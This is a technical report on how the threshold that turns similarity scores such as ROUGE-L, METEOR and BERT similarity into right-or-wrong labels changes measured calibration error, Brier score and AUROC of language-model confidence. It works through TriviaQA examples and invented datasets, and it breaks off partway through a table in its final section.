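# How the correctness threshold changes measured confidence reliability in open-ended question answering

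## How is the reliability of a model's confidence measured, and where does the threshold enter?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. It will usually answer a factual question fluently whether or not it learned the fact in training. Researchers therefore try to give each answer a number, called a confidence measure, that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. An uncertainty measure does the same, except that higher values mean the answer is more likely to be wrong. If the confidence measure is reliable, a user or a piece of software can accept the high-confidence answers and check or discard the rest.

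Researchers measure the reliability of a model's confidence by comparing it with correctness over hundreds or thousands of questions. Correctness is a stand-in, since uncertainty has no ground truth of its own, and *Position* (2026) criticizes the whole procedure for this reason. In open-ended question answering, where the model replies in free text, correctness is itself hard to determine. Researchers usually use a scorer, which is any rule or model that grades answers. It rates how closely an answer resembles the reference answer, the one the dataset supplies as correct. Researchers must then choose a cut-off, called the correctness threshold, that turns this grade into "right" or "wrong".

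### Free text and multiple choice

Much of the research on confidence uses *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a set of quiz questions gathered from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. One question asks which 1961 commando film the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War inspired, and the reference answer is "The Guns of Navarone". Suppose a model replies, "That would be The Guns of Navarone, starring Gregory Peck." A human reader would mark this right, but a program that requires the reply to match the reference answer exactly would mark it wrong.

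Lists of alternative names help a little. When the answer is the title of a Wikipedia article, as it is for about 93% of the questions, TriviaQA also accepts Wikipedia's aliases for it. Joshi and colleagues manually checked 100 answers from a reading-comprehension system of the time that their scoring had counted as errors. Three were valid answers that the key still lacked, and another 12 were partly correct, such as "Napoleonic" where the key had "Napoleonic Wars". A longer list of aliases would have corrected the scoring of the three, but for answers like "Napoleonic" someone has to decide how much of an answer is enough.

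Multiple choice needs no correctness threshold. If the same question came with four film titles lettered A to D, a program would simply compare the model's letter with the key. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) uses both formats with the same three models. It grades answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by matching letters. For free-text answers, it first looks for a matching alias. If there is none, a second model estimates whether the answer and an alias logically imply each other, with a cut-off of 0.5. Fewer than 4% of questions reach this step, so the threshold can affect only a small share of the grades in that study. In a study that grades every answer by a similarity score, every grade depends on the threshold.

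In an early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues tested T5, BART and GPT-2, then strong models, on questions with a limited set of candidate answers. They computed the probability of each candidate and divided it by the total for all candidates, which gave every answer a confidence between 0 and 1. The results were poor. For example, on a question about which process produces oxygen and sugar, T5 put practically all its probability on respiration and none on photosynthesis. The researchers also considered free-form datasets but reported no results for them, because a paraphrase of a correct answer is still correct and they saw no good way to judge the outputs. They left the problem to future work.

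### The five stages of an evaluation

Later researchers got round the obstacle by grading the answers and cutting the grades in two. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, for instance, counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which reflects the words two texts share in the same order, exceeded 0.3. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, set out the workflow that had become common by then. It has five stages:

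1. The model generates an answer to each question in the dataset.
2. A scorer compares the answer with the reference answer and returns a correctness score A, usually between 0 and 1.
3. The threshold τ converts the score into a thresholded label, Y = 1[A ≥ τ]. The label is 1 ("correct") if A is at least τ and 0 ("incorrect") otherwise.
4. A confidence measure assigns the answer a value C.
5. A metric summarises, over the whole dataset, how well the values of C agree with the labels Y.

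The rest of this report is about the third stage, which the reply about Gregory Peck illustrates. The reply contains all four words of the reference answer plus six others, so it scores about 0.57 on the version of ROUGE-L that penalizes both missing and surplus words. The reply and the model's confidence stay the same whatever the threshold, but the reply counts as correct with τ at 0.3 or 0.5 and as an error with τ at 0.7. If the model was confident, the reply counts as a confident error at 0.7.

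The third stage also discards information. With τ at 0.3, an answer that scores 0.31 gets the same label as a perfect match, and an answer that scores 0.29 gets the same label as one that shares no words with the reference. The metric in the fifth stage uses only these labels.

### Common confidence measures

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts the many existing measures by the evidence they use: token probabilities, consistency among several outputs, the model's internal states, or the model's own assessment of its answer. Four measures, or groups of measures, recur in the work on thresholds.

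Sequence likelihood is the probability the model assigned to the exact answer it gave, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Each additional token multiplies the product by a number below one, so long answers look less likely than short ones. Many researchers correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, accounts for answers that differ in wording but share a meaning. The method draws several answers to the same question, groups those that imply one another, adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups. In their example, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 over the three strings, which suggests real doubt, but it falls to 0.33 when the two Paris answers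 are merged.

Agreement among sampled answers can also measure confidence without any probabilities. One method averages the similarity between every pair of samples, and a cruder one counts the distinct meanings. Kuhn and colleagues sampled ten answers per TriviaQA question from OPT, an open 30-billion-parameter model from 2022. The samples had an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model had answered correctly and 3.89 when it had not.

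Verbalised confidence is confidence that a model states in words when prompted, for example by saying it is 80% sure. The method works with any model that returns text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) write in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that models trained to follow instructions sometimes do better on this measure than on their raw token probabilities, but that the stated figure also changes with the wording of the prompt.

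These measures use different scales. When Huang and colleagues applied several of them to GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, some semantic entropy values exceeded 100, while the measures based on average similarity always fall between 0 and 1. They also don't all describe the same thing. Sequence likelihood applies to a particular answer, whereas semantic entropy has one value per question, whichever answer the model finally gives.

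### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure can be judged on calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if its values match the observed frequency of correct answers, so that 70% of answers with 70% confidence are correct. Formally, P(Y = 1 | C = p) = p for every value p, where C is the confidence and Y = 1 means the answer is correct. The measure discriminates well if correct answers tend to get higher values than incorrect ones, even if the values are not calibrated.

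Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, or vice versa. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that reports 0.7 for every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to pick out the errors. Conversely, if a measure ranks every right answer above every wrong one, dividing all its values by ten preserves the ranking but destroys the calibration. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between scores that represent true probabilities of success and scores that only help a user decide when to abstain.

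The most common metric of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m, acc is the fraction of them with the label 1, and conf is their mean confidence. For example, suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.4. If 45 of the 60 (75%) and 16 of the 40 (40%) are correct, confidence differs from accuracy by 0.15 in the first bin and 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. The result depends on the number of bins and where their edges lie, and few papers justify that choice.

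The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and label:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-Y_i)^2$$

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower scores are better. The model that always reports 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.21, because each right answer contributes 0.09 and each wrong one 0.49. A confidence measure that gave 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one would have a Brier score of zero.

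For discrimination alone the standard metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a plot, but an equivalent definition by pairs is easier to work with:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr\bigl(C^{+}>C^{-}\bigr)$$

The AUROC is the probability that C⁺, the confidence of a randomly chosen correct answer, is higher than C⁻, the confidence of a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. For example, if three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones have 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. With OPT on TriviaQA, Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy and 0.79 for the number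 of distinct meanings.

Many papers also report two measures related to AUROC. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) summarises how much accuracy rises among the remaining answers as the least confident ones are removed first. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises the trade-off between precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that are accepted).

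AUROC is the most common metric in current practice. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation, published between 2020 and March 2026, and found AUROC in about 60% of them, with ECE and the Brier score still popular. One reason is that AUROC depends only on how a confidence measure ranks the answers, so the measure can be on any scale. ECE and the Brier score need values between 0 and 1, so a measure such as semantic entropy must be converted first. Some of the conversions that Kang and colleagues list, including isotonic regression, are learned from correctness labels. When those labels come from a threshold τ, the choice of τ affects both the conversion and the final comparison of confidence with correctness.

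Kuhn and colleagues had a more principled reason to prefer AUROC for free text. A model's likelihood applies to a string of tokens, while correctness depends on meaning. In the Paris example, the answer "Paris" has a likelihood of 0.5, although the model puts 0.9 on that meaning, so the Brier score would be 0.25 when 0.01 would be fair. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, by contrast, find AUROC the less useful kind of metric in deployment, because it doesn't show whether the confidence figures mean anything. Kuhn and colleagues' objection to the Brier score is sound for sequence likelihood but weaker for verbalised confidence, which already refers to whether the answer is right. Otherwise, the choice of metric depends on how the confidence will be used. A ranking is enough to send the least certain tenth of answers to a human checker, but weighing the chance of an error against its consequences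 requires the number itself.

Kang and colleagues class AUROC as "threshold-independent" because it covers every cut-off a user might apply to the confidence C when deciding which answers to accept. AUROC still depends on the correctness threshold τ, which is applied to A two stages earlier. It is calculated from pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and τ determines which answers count as correct.

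In their standard form, ECE and the Brier score also require every answer to be labelled either right or wrong. ECE computes a bin's accuracy by counting the labels equal to 1, and the Brier score subtracts the label from the confidence. AUARC and AUPRC have the same requirement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do not consider this an obstacle where a standard threshold can make the correctness check binary. Such a standard threshold probably does not exist for similarity scores on free text. Huang and colleagues see no principled way to set τ, and they describe the usual choice as a heuristic.

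## Why do ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERT similarity not separate right answers from wrong ones?

ROUGE-L, METEOR and BERT similarity measure how closely a reply resembles the reference answer. ROUGE-L and METEOR compare words, while BERT similarity compares numerical representations of the texts. None of the three uses the question. A reply that repeats the reference word for word is nearly always right, but a less exact match is weaker evidence. Some right answers share no words with the reference, and some wrong ones share most of them. The scores of right and wrong answers therefore overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some answers.

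The two word-based scorers were designed for other tasks. Chin-Yew Lin designed the ROUGE family in 2004 to grade summaries, and METEOR began as a score for machine translation. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, point out that researchers first applied word overlap to question-answering systems trained for the dataset being tested. Those systems had learned to reply in the style of the reference answers. A general-purpose language model without that training may give the same answer in a full sentence or in different words.

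### ROUGE-L

The L stands for the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If the reply has m words, the reference has n words and the LCS has ℓ words, then

$$P=\frac{\ell}{m},\qquad R=\frac{\ell}{n},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\ell}{m+n}$$

Precision (P) is the share of the reply's words that match, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that match. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so both extra and missing words lower it. Research on confidence usually uses F1. The common Python package for these scores, rouge-score, lowercases both texts and replaces punctuation with spaces before comparing them.

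Huang and colleagues print dozens of TriviaQA questions, each with the reference answer and the reply of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model widely used in 2023. They do not give the replies' ROUGE-L scores, but readers can calculate them by hand. Three of these pairs show the problem.

One question is what provoked the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The reference answer is "a football match", and the model's answer, "A soccer match", is correct. Their longest common subsequence is "a match", which is two words, so the ROUGE-L F1 is 4/6, or 0.67.

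Another question asks for the only two musical notes that have no flats. The reference answer is "c and f", so the reply "B and F" is wrong by the reference. The LCS is "and f", so F1 is again 0.67.

The third question is about a Welsh village. The reference is "llandewi breffi" and the reply is "Llanddewi Brefi", a different spelling of the same name. The two texts have no word in common, so F1 is 0.

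No threshold sorts these three replies correctly. A threshold of 0 accepts all three. Any τ above 0 and up to 0.67 accepts the football match and the musical notes but rejects the village, which makes two errors. Any higher τ rejects all three, which also makes two errors. Using recall instead of F1 would change nothing, because the reply and the reference are the same length in each pair.

### Other sources of error

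The reply about the war lost a third of its score because it said "soccer" instead of "football". When the reference is one word, answering with a synonym lowers the score from 1 to 0. Writing numbers or units differently causes similar losses. For the prize at the Crufts dog show, the reference is "100 pounds" and the model replied "£100". The package discards the pound sign, so only "100" matches and F1 is 0.67. A reply of "One hundred pounds" would score 0.4.

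ROUGE-L compares whole words, so a one-letter difference lowers the score as much as a different word would. The village name has one such difference in each of its two words. Sometimes the spelling mistake is in the reference answer. The dataset gives "nots county" as the football club with the most league games, so the correct reply, "Notts County", scores 0.5.

Wrong answers can gain points from function words such as "the" and "and". Asked where the other players should stand during a penalty shoot-out, the model replied "Outside of the penalty area". The reference answer is "in the centre circle", and the shared "the" gives the reply an F1 of 0.22. One article makes little difference in a long summary but is a third of a three-word answer. Half of the credit for the answer "B and F" comes from "and".

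A reply can also be right but missing from the reference answers. One question asks what is better than none, according to a traditional English proverb. The reference is "half a loaf" and the model replied "A bad excuse". English has both proverbs, so the reply is defensible. It scores 0.33, just above the threshold of 0.3 that Kuhn and colleagues used, but only because both texts contain the word "a".

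Another question asks for any year in the life of Henry the Navigator, and the reference is "1394-1460". The model answered with the whole range and scored 1. A single year such as "1420", which the question asks for, would score 0. Scoring programs often compare a reply with several reference answers and keep the highest score, but here the list would need 67 separate years.

Partly right answers raise a different problem, because people may disagree about them too. When asked who pulls the cat out of the well in a nursery rhyme, the model replied "Tommy", which scores 0.5 against the reference "little Tommy Stout". On a question about dragon boat racing, the reply "A drummer" scores 0.67 against the reference "a drummer and drum". Both replies leave out two words of the reference. The second scores higher because it matches two words instead of one, but one of those two is "a", so the higher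 score does not mean that it is a more complete answer.

A reference may contain more than the question requires. One question asks which of the Spice Girls advertised a chocolate bar, and its reference is "emma bunton (baby spice)". The reply "Emma Bunton" would be completely right but would score 0.67, the same as the wrong pair of musical notes.

### Answers in full sentences

Length affects F1 even when the reply contains the exact reference answer. One TriviaQA question asks for the name of the mechanical shark used in the film *Jaws*, and the reference is "bruce". The reply "Bruce" has an F1 of 1. Suppose a model instead replied, "The name of the mechanical shark in Jaws was Bruce." Only one of this reply's ten words matches the reference. Recall is still 1, but precision is 1/10 and F1 falls to 2/11, or 0.18.

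In general, if a reply of m words contains the whole reference of n words, then ℓ = n and F1 is 2n/(m + n). Setting this equal to or greater than τ and solving for m gives the longest reply that can pass:

$$m\le n\left(\frac{2}{\tau}-1\right)$$

| Words in the reference | Longest passing reply, τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 words | 3 words | 1 word |
| 2 | 11 words | 6 words | 3 words |
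| 4 | 22 words | 12 words | 7 words |

For right answers of this kind, the correctness threshold is a word limit, and a tight one because most reference answers are short. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) found that most references in several common question-answering datasets had only one or two words. Santilli and colleagues instructed the models they tested to reply in a brief but complete sentence. If the reference is a single word, a right answer in a six-word sentence fails even at τ = 0.3.

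Santilli and colleagues found this effect in real answers. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024, answer 450 factual questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, and four people judged each answer. Among answers on which all four judges agreed, ROUGE-L F1 depended heavily on length and favoured short answers, which made it hard to find a suitable threshold. Some confidence measures also depend on length, so these errors can favour one measure over another.

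Santilli and colleagues also tested ROUGE-L recall, which avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the length of the reply. They used a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the reply in the right order. The ten-word sentence about Bruce passes, but so would "It was either Bruce, Jaws or Orca" and "It was not Bruce". Santilli and colleagues warn about the first type of reply, in which a model lists several wrong answers along with the right one. Recall doesn't help with paraphrase or spelling either. "A soccer match" still gets 0.67 and "Llanddewi Brefi" still gets 0.

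### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to improve on BLEU, an earlier machine translation score that counts matching sequences of words and does not directly account for recall. METEOR first pairs up the words of the two texts in three passes, matching identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and then synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of English word meanings. Each pass considers only the words still unpaired.

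The program calculates precision and recall from the paired words and combines them in a mean that gives most of the weight to recall:

$$F_{\mathrm{mean}}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P}$$

It then applies a penalty for broken word order. For this, the program groups the paired words into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts:

$$\mathrm{Penalty}=0.5\left(\frac{\mathrm{chunks}}{\mathrm{matches}}\right)^{3},\qquad \mathrm{Score}=F_{\mathrm{mean}}\,(1-\mathrm{Penalty})$$

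In an example from Banerjee and Lavie, the translation is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference has an extra "then" before "spoke". All six words of the translation match, in two chunks. Precision is 1, recall is 6/7 and the weighted mean is 0.87. The penalty is 0.5 × (2/6)³, or about 0.02, so the final score is 0.85.

The penalty is reasonable for sentences but not for single words. A one-word match is always one chunk, so the ratio of chunks to matches is 1 and the penalty is at its maximum of 0.5. If the reference is "bruce" and the reply is "Bruce", precision, recall and the weighted mean are all 1, but the score is 0.5. For an exact match of n words, the score is 1 − 0.5/n³, which gives 0.94 for two words and 0.98 for three. Any threshold above 0.5 therefore marks every one-word answer wrong, even one identical to the reference.

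Current software still has this property. NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing, uses the 2005 parameters by default. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and evaluation code, distributes a version of METEOR that calls NLTK with the same values. According to NLTK's *Sample usage for meteor*, an identical six-word sentence should score about 0.998, as the formula predicts, and a scrambled version of it scores 0.5. A perfect one-word answer also scores 0.5.

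The developers of the original METEOR program added an exception for identical texts in 2006. NLTK has no such exception, as the value of 0.998 shows. Huang and colleagues list NLTK among their libraries and report METEOR results on TriviaQA, so the one-word effect probably influenced those results.

Other scorers penalize short answers even more. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard implementation of ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, returns zero if either text has fewer than two words. The standard implementation of BLEU, which counts longer sequences, returns zero if either has fewer than four. "Bruce" therefore scores 0 against "bruce" on both. On the same datasets, ROUGE-L nearly always agrees with ROUGE-1, which counts single words, because a one-word answer has no word order.

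The table applies the formulas for ROUGE-L and METEOR to seven of the replies that Huang and colleagues print.

| Reference | Reply | Verdict | ROUGE-L F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bruce | Bruce | right | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| a football match | A soccer match | right | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| nots county | Notts County | right | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| llandewi breffi | Llanddewi Brefi | right | 0.00 | 0.00 |
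| a drummer and drum | A drummer | partly right | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| little tommy stout | Tommy | partly right | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| c and f | B and F | wrong | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The only clearly wrong reply has the highest METEOR score. Its two matching words, "and" and "F", are adjacent and form one chunk, so the penalty is small. In "A soccer match", the differing word separates the two matching words into two chunks, so the reply gets the full penalty. The synonym pass does not help, because WordNet lists soccer as a kind of football, not as a synonym for it. If the two words counted as synonyms, "A soccer match" would score 0.98.

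METEOR handles long replies better than ROUGE-L F1 because it gives recall more weight. Ignoring punctuation, the ten-word reply about *The Guns of Navarone* has an F1 of 0.57 but a METEOR score of 0.86. The gain is smaller when the reference is a single word. The ten-word sentence about Bruce has an F1 of 0.18 and a METEOR score of 0.26.

### BERT similarity and BERTScore

BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. It converts text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar embeddings. Researchers use embeddings to grade answers in two ways, which are easy to confuse because both have BERT in the name.

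The "BERT similarity" of Huang and colleagues uses one vector for each text. An encoder called Sentence-BERT converts the whole reply into a vector u of 768 numbers and the reference into another vector v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the vectors had two numbers instead of 768, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96.

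BERTScore instead keeps a separate vector for every token. It compares each token of the reply with all the tokens of the reference and keeps the highest cosine. The average of these values over the reply is the precision. The same procedure in the other direction, from the reference to the reply, gives the recall, and the two combine into an F1 as before. If c₁ to c_m are the token vectors of the reply and r₁ to r_n those of the reference, then

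$$P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_i \cos(c_j,r_i),\qquad R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \cos(c_j,r_i)$$

Both methods give credit for related words, which ROUGE-L does not. As an invented example, suppose that in BERTScore "soccer" and "football" have a cosine of 0.8 and identical words have a cosine of 1. "A soccer match" then scores (1 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or 0.93, against "a football match", where ROUGE-L gave 0.67. But B and C are both names of notes and letters of the alphabet, so their vectors may be close as well. If their cosine is also 0.8, "B and F" scores 0.93 too. Related words raise the score whether or not the relation makes the answer right.

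BERT similarity has a serious weakness on quiz questions, because a wrong answer is usually the same type of thing as the right one. Asked which actor plays the interviewer in *Interview with the Vampire*, GPT-3.5-turbo named Brad Pitt instead of Christian Slater. Asked for a bravery award first made in 1995, it answered the George Cross, where the reference is "conspicuous gallantry". ROUGE-L correctly gives both replies 0. An embedding model may well give the names of two actors, or two medals, similar vectors, because such names appear in similar contexts in its training text.

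Measurements over whole datasets support the general concern. Santilli and colleagues plotted BERTScore and Sentence-BERT similarity against answer length, as they did for ROUGE-L, and found that neither reliably separated right answers from wrong ones without a carefully chosen threshold. Of the scorers they examined, only an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade the answer) and AlignScore (a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent) did so regardless of length. The paper does not list embedding scores for individual wrong answers, so the idea that answers of the same type cause the overlap is plausible but untested.

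The metrics also differ in scale. Santilli and colleagues used a threshold of 0.8 for BERTScore, the value that agreed best with their human judges, and tried both 0.4 and 0.9 for Sentence-BERT. They used a different encoder from Huang and colleagues, so the cosine similarities in the two studies may not be comparable. Word-based scores differ in scale too. Ielanskyi and colleagues note that BLEU values on short answers are generally low, which makes the common threshold of 0.5 a poor choice for BLEU even where it might work for ROUGE-L.

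### Quiz answers and paper titles

The position of the threshold matters most when many scores lie close to it. Huang and colleagues plotted the ROUGE-L scores of GPT-3.5-turbo on two tasks. On TriviaQA, the scores cluster near 0 and 1. The other task, Meadow, asks the model to write titles for 1,000 abstracts of COVID-19 research. Each title is scored against the published one, and many of the scores fall in the middle of the scale.

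ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer higher than a right one. Suppose a paper is titled "Effects of Early Steroid Treatment on Mortality in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients" and a model proposes "Early Steroid Use and Survival in Inpatients with COVID-19", which is also a good title. ROUGE-L counts "COVID-19" as two words, so the published title has 12 words, the proposed one has 10, and their longest common subsequence has 5. F1 is 10/22, or 0.45, which passes at τ = 0.3 and fails at τ = 0.5. If the model had instead copied the published title but replaced "Early" with "Late", it would have misdescribed the study and scored 0.92.

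Answer length explains part of the contrast between the two tasks. If the reply and the reference each have one word, F1 can only be 0 or 1. If each has two words, F1 can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Comparing a ten-word title with a twelve-word title allows eleven values, from 0 to 0.91. The TriviaQA scores therefore cluster partly because the answers are short. Huang and colleagues' prompt encouraged short answers by including a sample question before each real one, with the single word "House" as its answer. If the prompt had asked for complete sentences, many right answers that scored 1 would have scored in the lower half of the scale, even with the same questions and the same model knowledge.

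Answers can also be mislabeled when their scores form two clusters. "Llanddewi Brefi" is a right answer in the cluster at 0, among the wrong ones, so any threshold above 0 labels it wrong. Moving τ from 0.3 to 0.7 on TriviaQA relabels only answers that score between those values, such as "A soccer match" and "B and F". The errors inside the clusters remain, so an evaluation's results may look stable even though some labels are wrong at every threshold.

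On Meadow the same move changes many more labels, and it is less clear what the labels mean. A question about the name of the shark in *Jaws* has one right answer, but a paper could have many good titles, and titles get gradually worse without any obvious point at which they become wrong. Better word matching would not create such a point. Huang and colleagues observe that researchers commonly keep the continuous score for open-ended tasks like this instead of dividing answers into right and wrong.

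## What happens to calibration error and AUROC, step by step, when the threshold moves?

Raising the correctness threshold τ can only turn "correct" labels into "incorrect" ones, so measured accuracy falls whenever the threshold passes an answer's score. Two small invented examples show what this does to ECE and AUROC.

### Ten answers with the same confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions and a scorer such as ROUGE-L gives the answers correctness scores of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.67, 1 and 1. The model states 70% confidence every time. All ten answers fall into the same confidence bin, so ECE is the absolute difference between 0.7 and the accuracy.

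At τ = 0.3, seven answers pass. Accuracy is 70% and ECE is 0, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. At τ = 0.5, the answers that scored 0.35 and 0.4 also fail, so accuracy drops to 50% and ECE rises to 0.2. At τ = 0.8, only the two answers that scored 1 pass, so accuracy is 20% and ECE is 0.5.

If another model gives the same ten answers but always states 50% confidence, it is underconfident by 20 percentage points at τ = 0.3, perfectly calibrated at τ = 0.5 and overconfident by 30 points at τ = 0.8.

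| Threshold | Accuracy | ECE, 70% stated | ECE, 50% stated | Brier score, 70% stated | Brier score, 50% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 0.2 (underconfident) | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2 (overconfident) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.5 (overconfident) | 0.3 (overconfident) | 0.41 | 0.25 |

The 70% model has the lower ECE at a threshold of 0.3, and the 50% model has the lower ECE at the other two. ECE also has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The 50% model's ECE values of 0.2 and 0.3 look similar, but correcting the model would require raising its confidence in one case and lowering it in the other.

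When an answer with confidence C changes from correct to incorrect, its squared error in the Brier score changes from (1 − C)² to C², a difference of 2C − 1. Relabelling an answer as incorrect therefore raises the Brier score if the model's confidence was above one half and lowers it if it was below. At exactly one half the score doesn't change, which is why the last column of the table is constant.

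### A limit on the change in ECE

ECE cannot change by an arbitrary amount when the threshold moves. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, write it in a form that makes the limit easy to derive. Instead of comparing two averages in each bin, they add up the differences between label and confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in B_m}(Y_i-C_i)\right|$$

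This equals the usual formula, because a bin's accuracy is the average of its labels Y and its mean confidence is the average of its values C.

Suppose the threshold rises from τ₁ to τ₂. The only labels that change belong to answers with τ₁ ≤ A < τ₂, and each of them goes from 1 to 0. If bin m contains k_m such answers, the quantity inside its absolute value falls by k_m/N. The absolute value of a number never changes by more than the number itself does, so the bin's contribution to ECE changes by at most k_m/N. Adding up the bins gives

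$$\bigl|\mathrm{ECE}(\tau_2)-\mathrm{ECE}(\tau_1)\bigr|\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{M}k_m\;=\;\frac{\#\{i:\tau_1\le A_i<\tau_2\}}{N}$$

ECE can differ between two thresholds by at most the share of answers that score between them, including any that score exactly τ₁.

In the ten-answer example, moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 changes two labels, so ECE can change by at most 0.2. The 70% model's ECE rises by that full amount. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 changes five labels, so the 50% model's ECE could change by up to 0.5, but it only rises from 0.2 to 0.3 because accuracy starts above the model's confidence and ends below it. With several bins, an increase in one bin's gap can also offset a decrease in another's. ECE can therefore change little even when many labels change.

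If a confidence measure is perfectly calibrated at the lower threshold, raising the threshold increases its ECE by exactly the fraction of answers relabelled as incorrect. Every bin starts with no gap between confidence and accuracy, and each relabelled answer lowers accuracy further below confidence. For example, if 12% of answers have correctness scores between 0.3 and 0.5, ECE rises from 0 at τ = 0.3 to 0.12 at τ = 0.5.

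The limit also explains why the threshold hardly affects ECE when scores cluster at 0 and 1. If every score is 0 or 1, all thresholds above 0 and up to 1 produce the same labels, and so the same ECE. If 97% of scores are exactly 0 or 1, moving the threshold within that range can change ECE by at most 0.03. The same move could change ECE much more for the paper titles in Meadow, where many ROUGE-L scores fall in the middle of the scale.

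Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, observed the mechanism in real answers by changing the grading rule instead of a numerical threshold. Their lenient rule accepts an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it, while their strict rule requires an exact match. Every answer that passes the strict rule also passes the lenient one, so switching from lenient to strict acts like raising the threshold. Over 15 combinations of five open models and three datasets, the switch lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average.

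Kim and Kang compared the calibration of verbalised confidence and token probability. They first computed the token probability of each answer after the bare question. This probability was below accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations, and verbalised confidence was above it in all 15. The strict rule therefore moved accuracy closer to the token probability and further from the verbalised confidence. The difference between the two ECEs changed by 0.181 on average, always in favour of the token probability. By the limit above, each ECE could change by at most 0.106 on average, and the difference between them by at most 0.212, so the measured change was close to the maximum.

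Computing the token probability after the prompt that had produced the answer gave a different result. Both measures were then overconfident, so the strict rule moved accuracy away from both, and the difference between their ECEs changed by only 0.005. A stricter rule affects the comparison between two measures most when one is underconfident and the other overconfident.

### Two confidence measures that change places

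A fall in accuracy doesn't affect AUROC directly, but relabelling a few answers can change which of two confidence measures has the higher AUROC. Suppose answers a, b, c and d have correctness scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Confidence measure X ranks them a, c, b, d from most to least confident, and measure Y ranks them b, a, c, d.

With τ at 0.8, only a is correct, so there are three pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. X ranks a above b, c and d, so its AUROC is 1. Y ranks a above c and d but below b, so its AUROC is 2/3, or 0.67.

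With τ at 0.5, a and b are correct, so there are four pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. X orders three of them correctly but ranks c above b, so its AUROC is 0.75. Y ranks both correct answers above both incorrect ones, so its AUROC is 1. X is therefore worse than Y at 0.5, although it is better at 0.8.

| Threshold | Correct answers | AUROC of X (a, c, b, d) | AUROC of Y (b, a, c, d) |
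|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | a, b, c | 1 | 1 |
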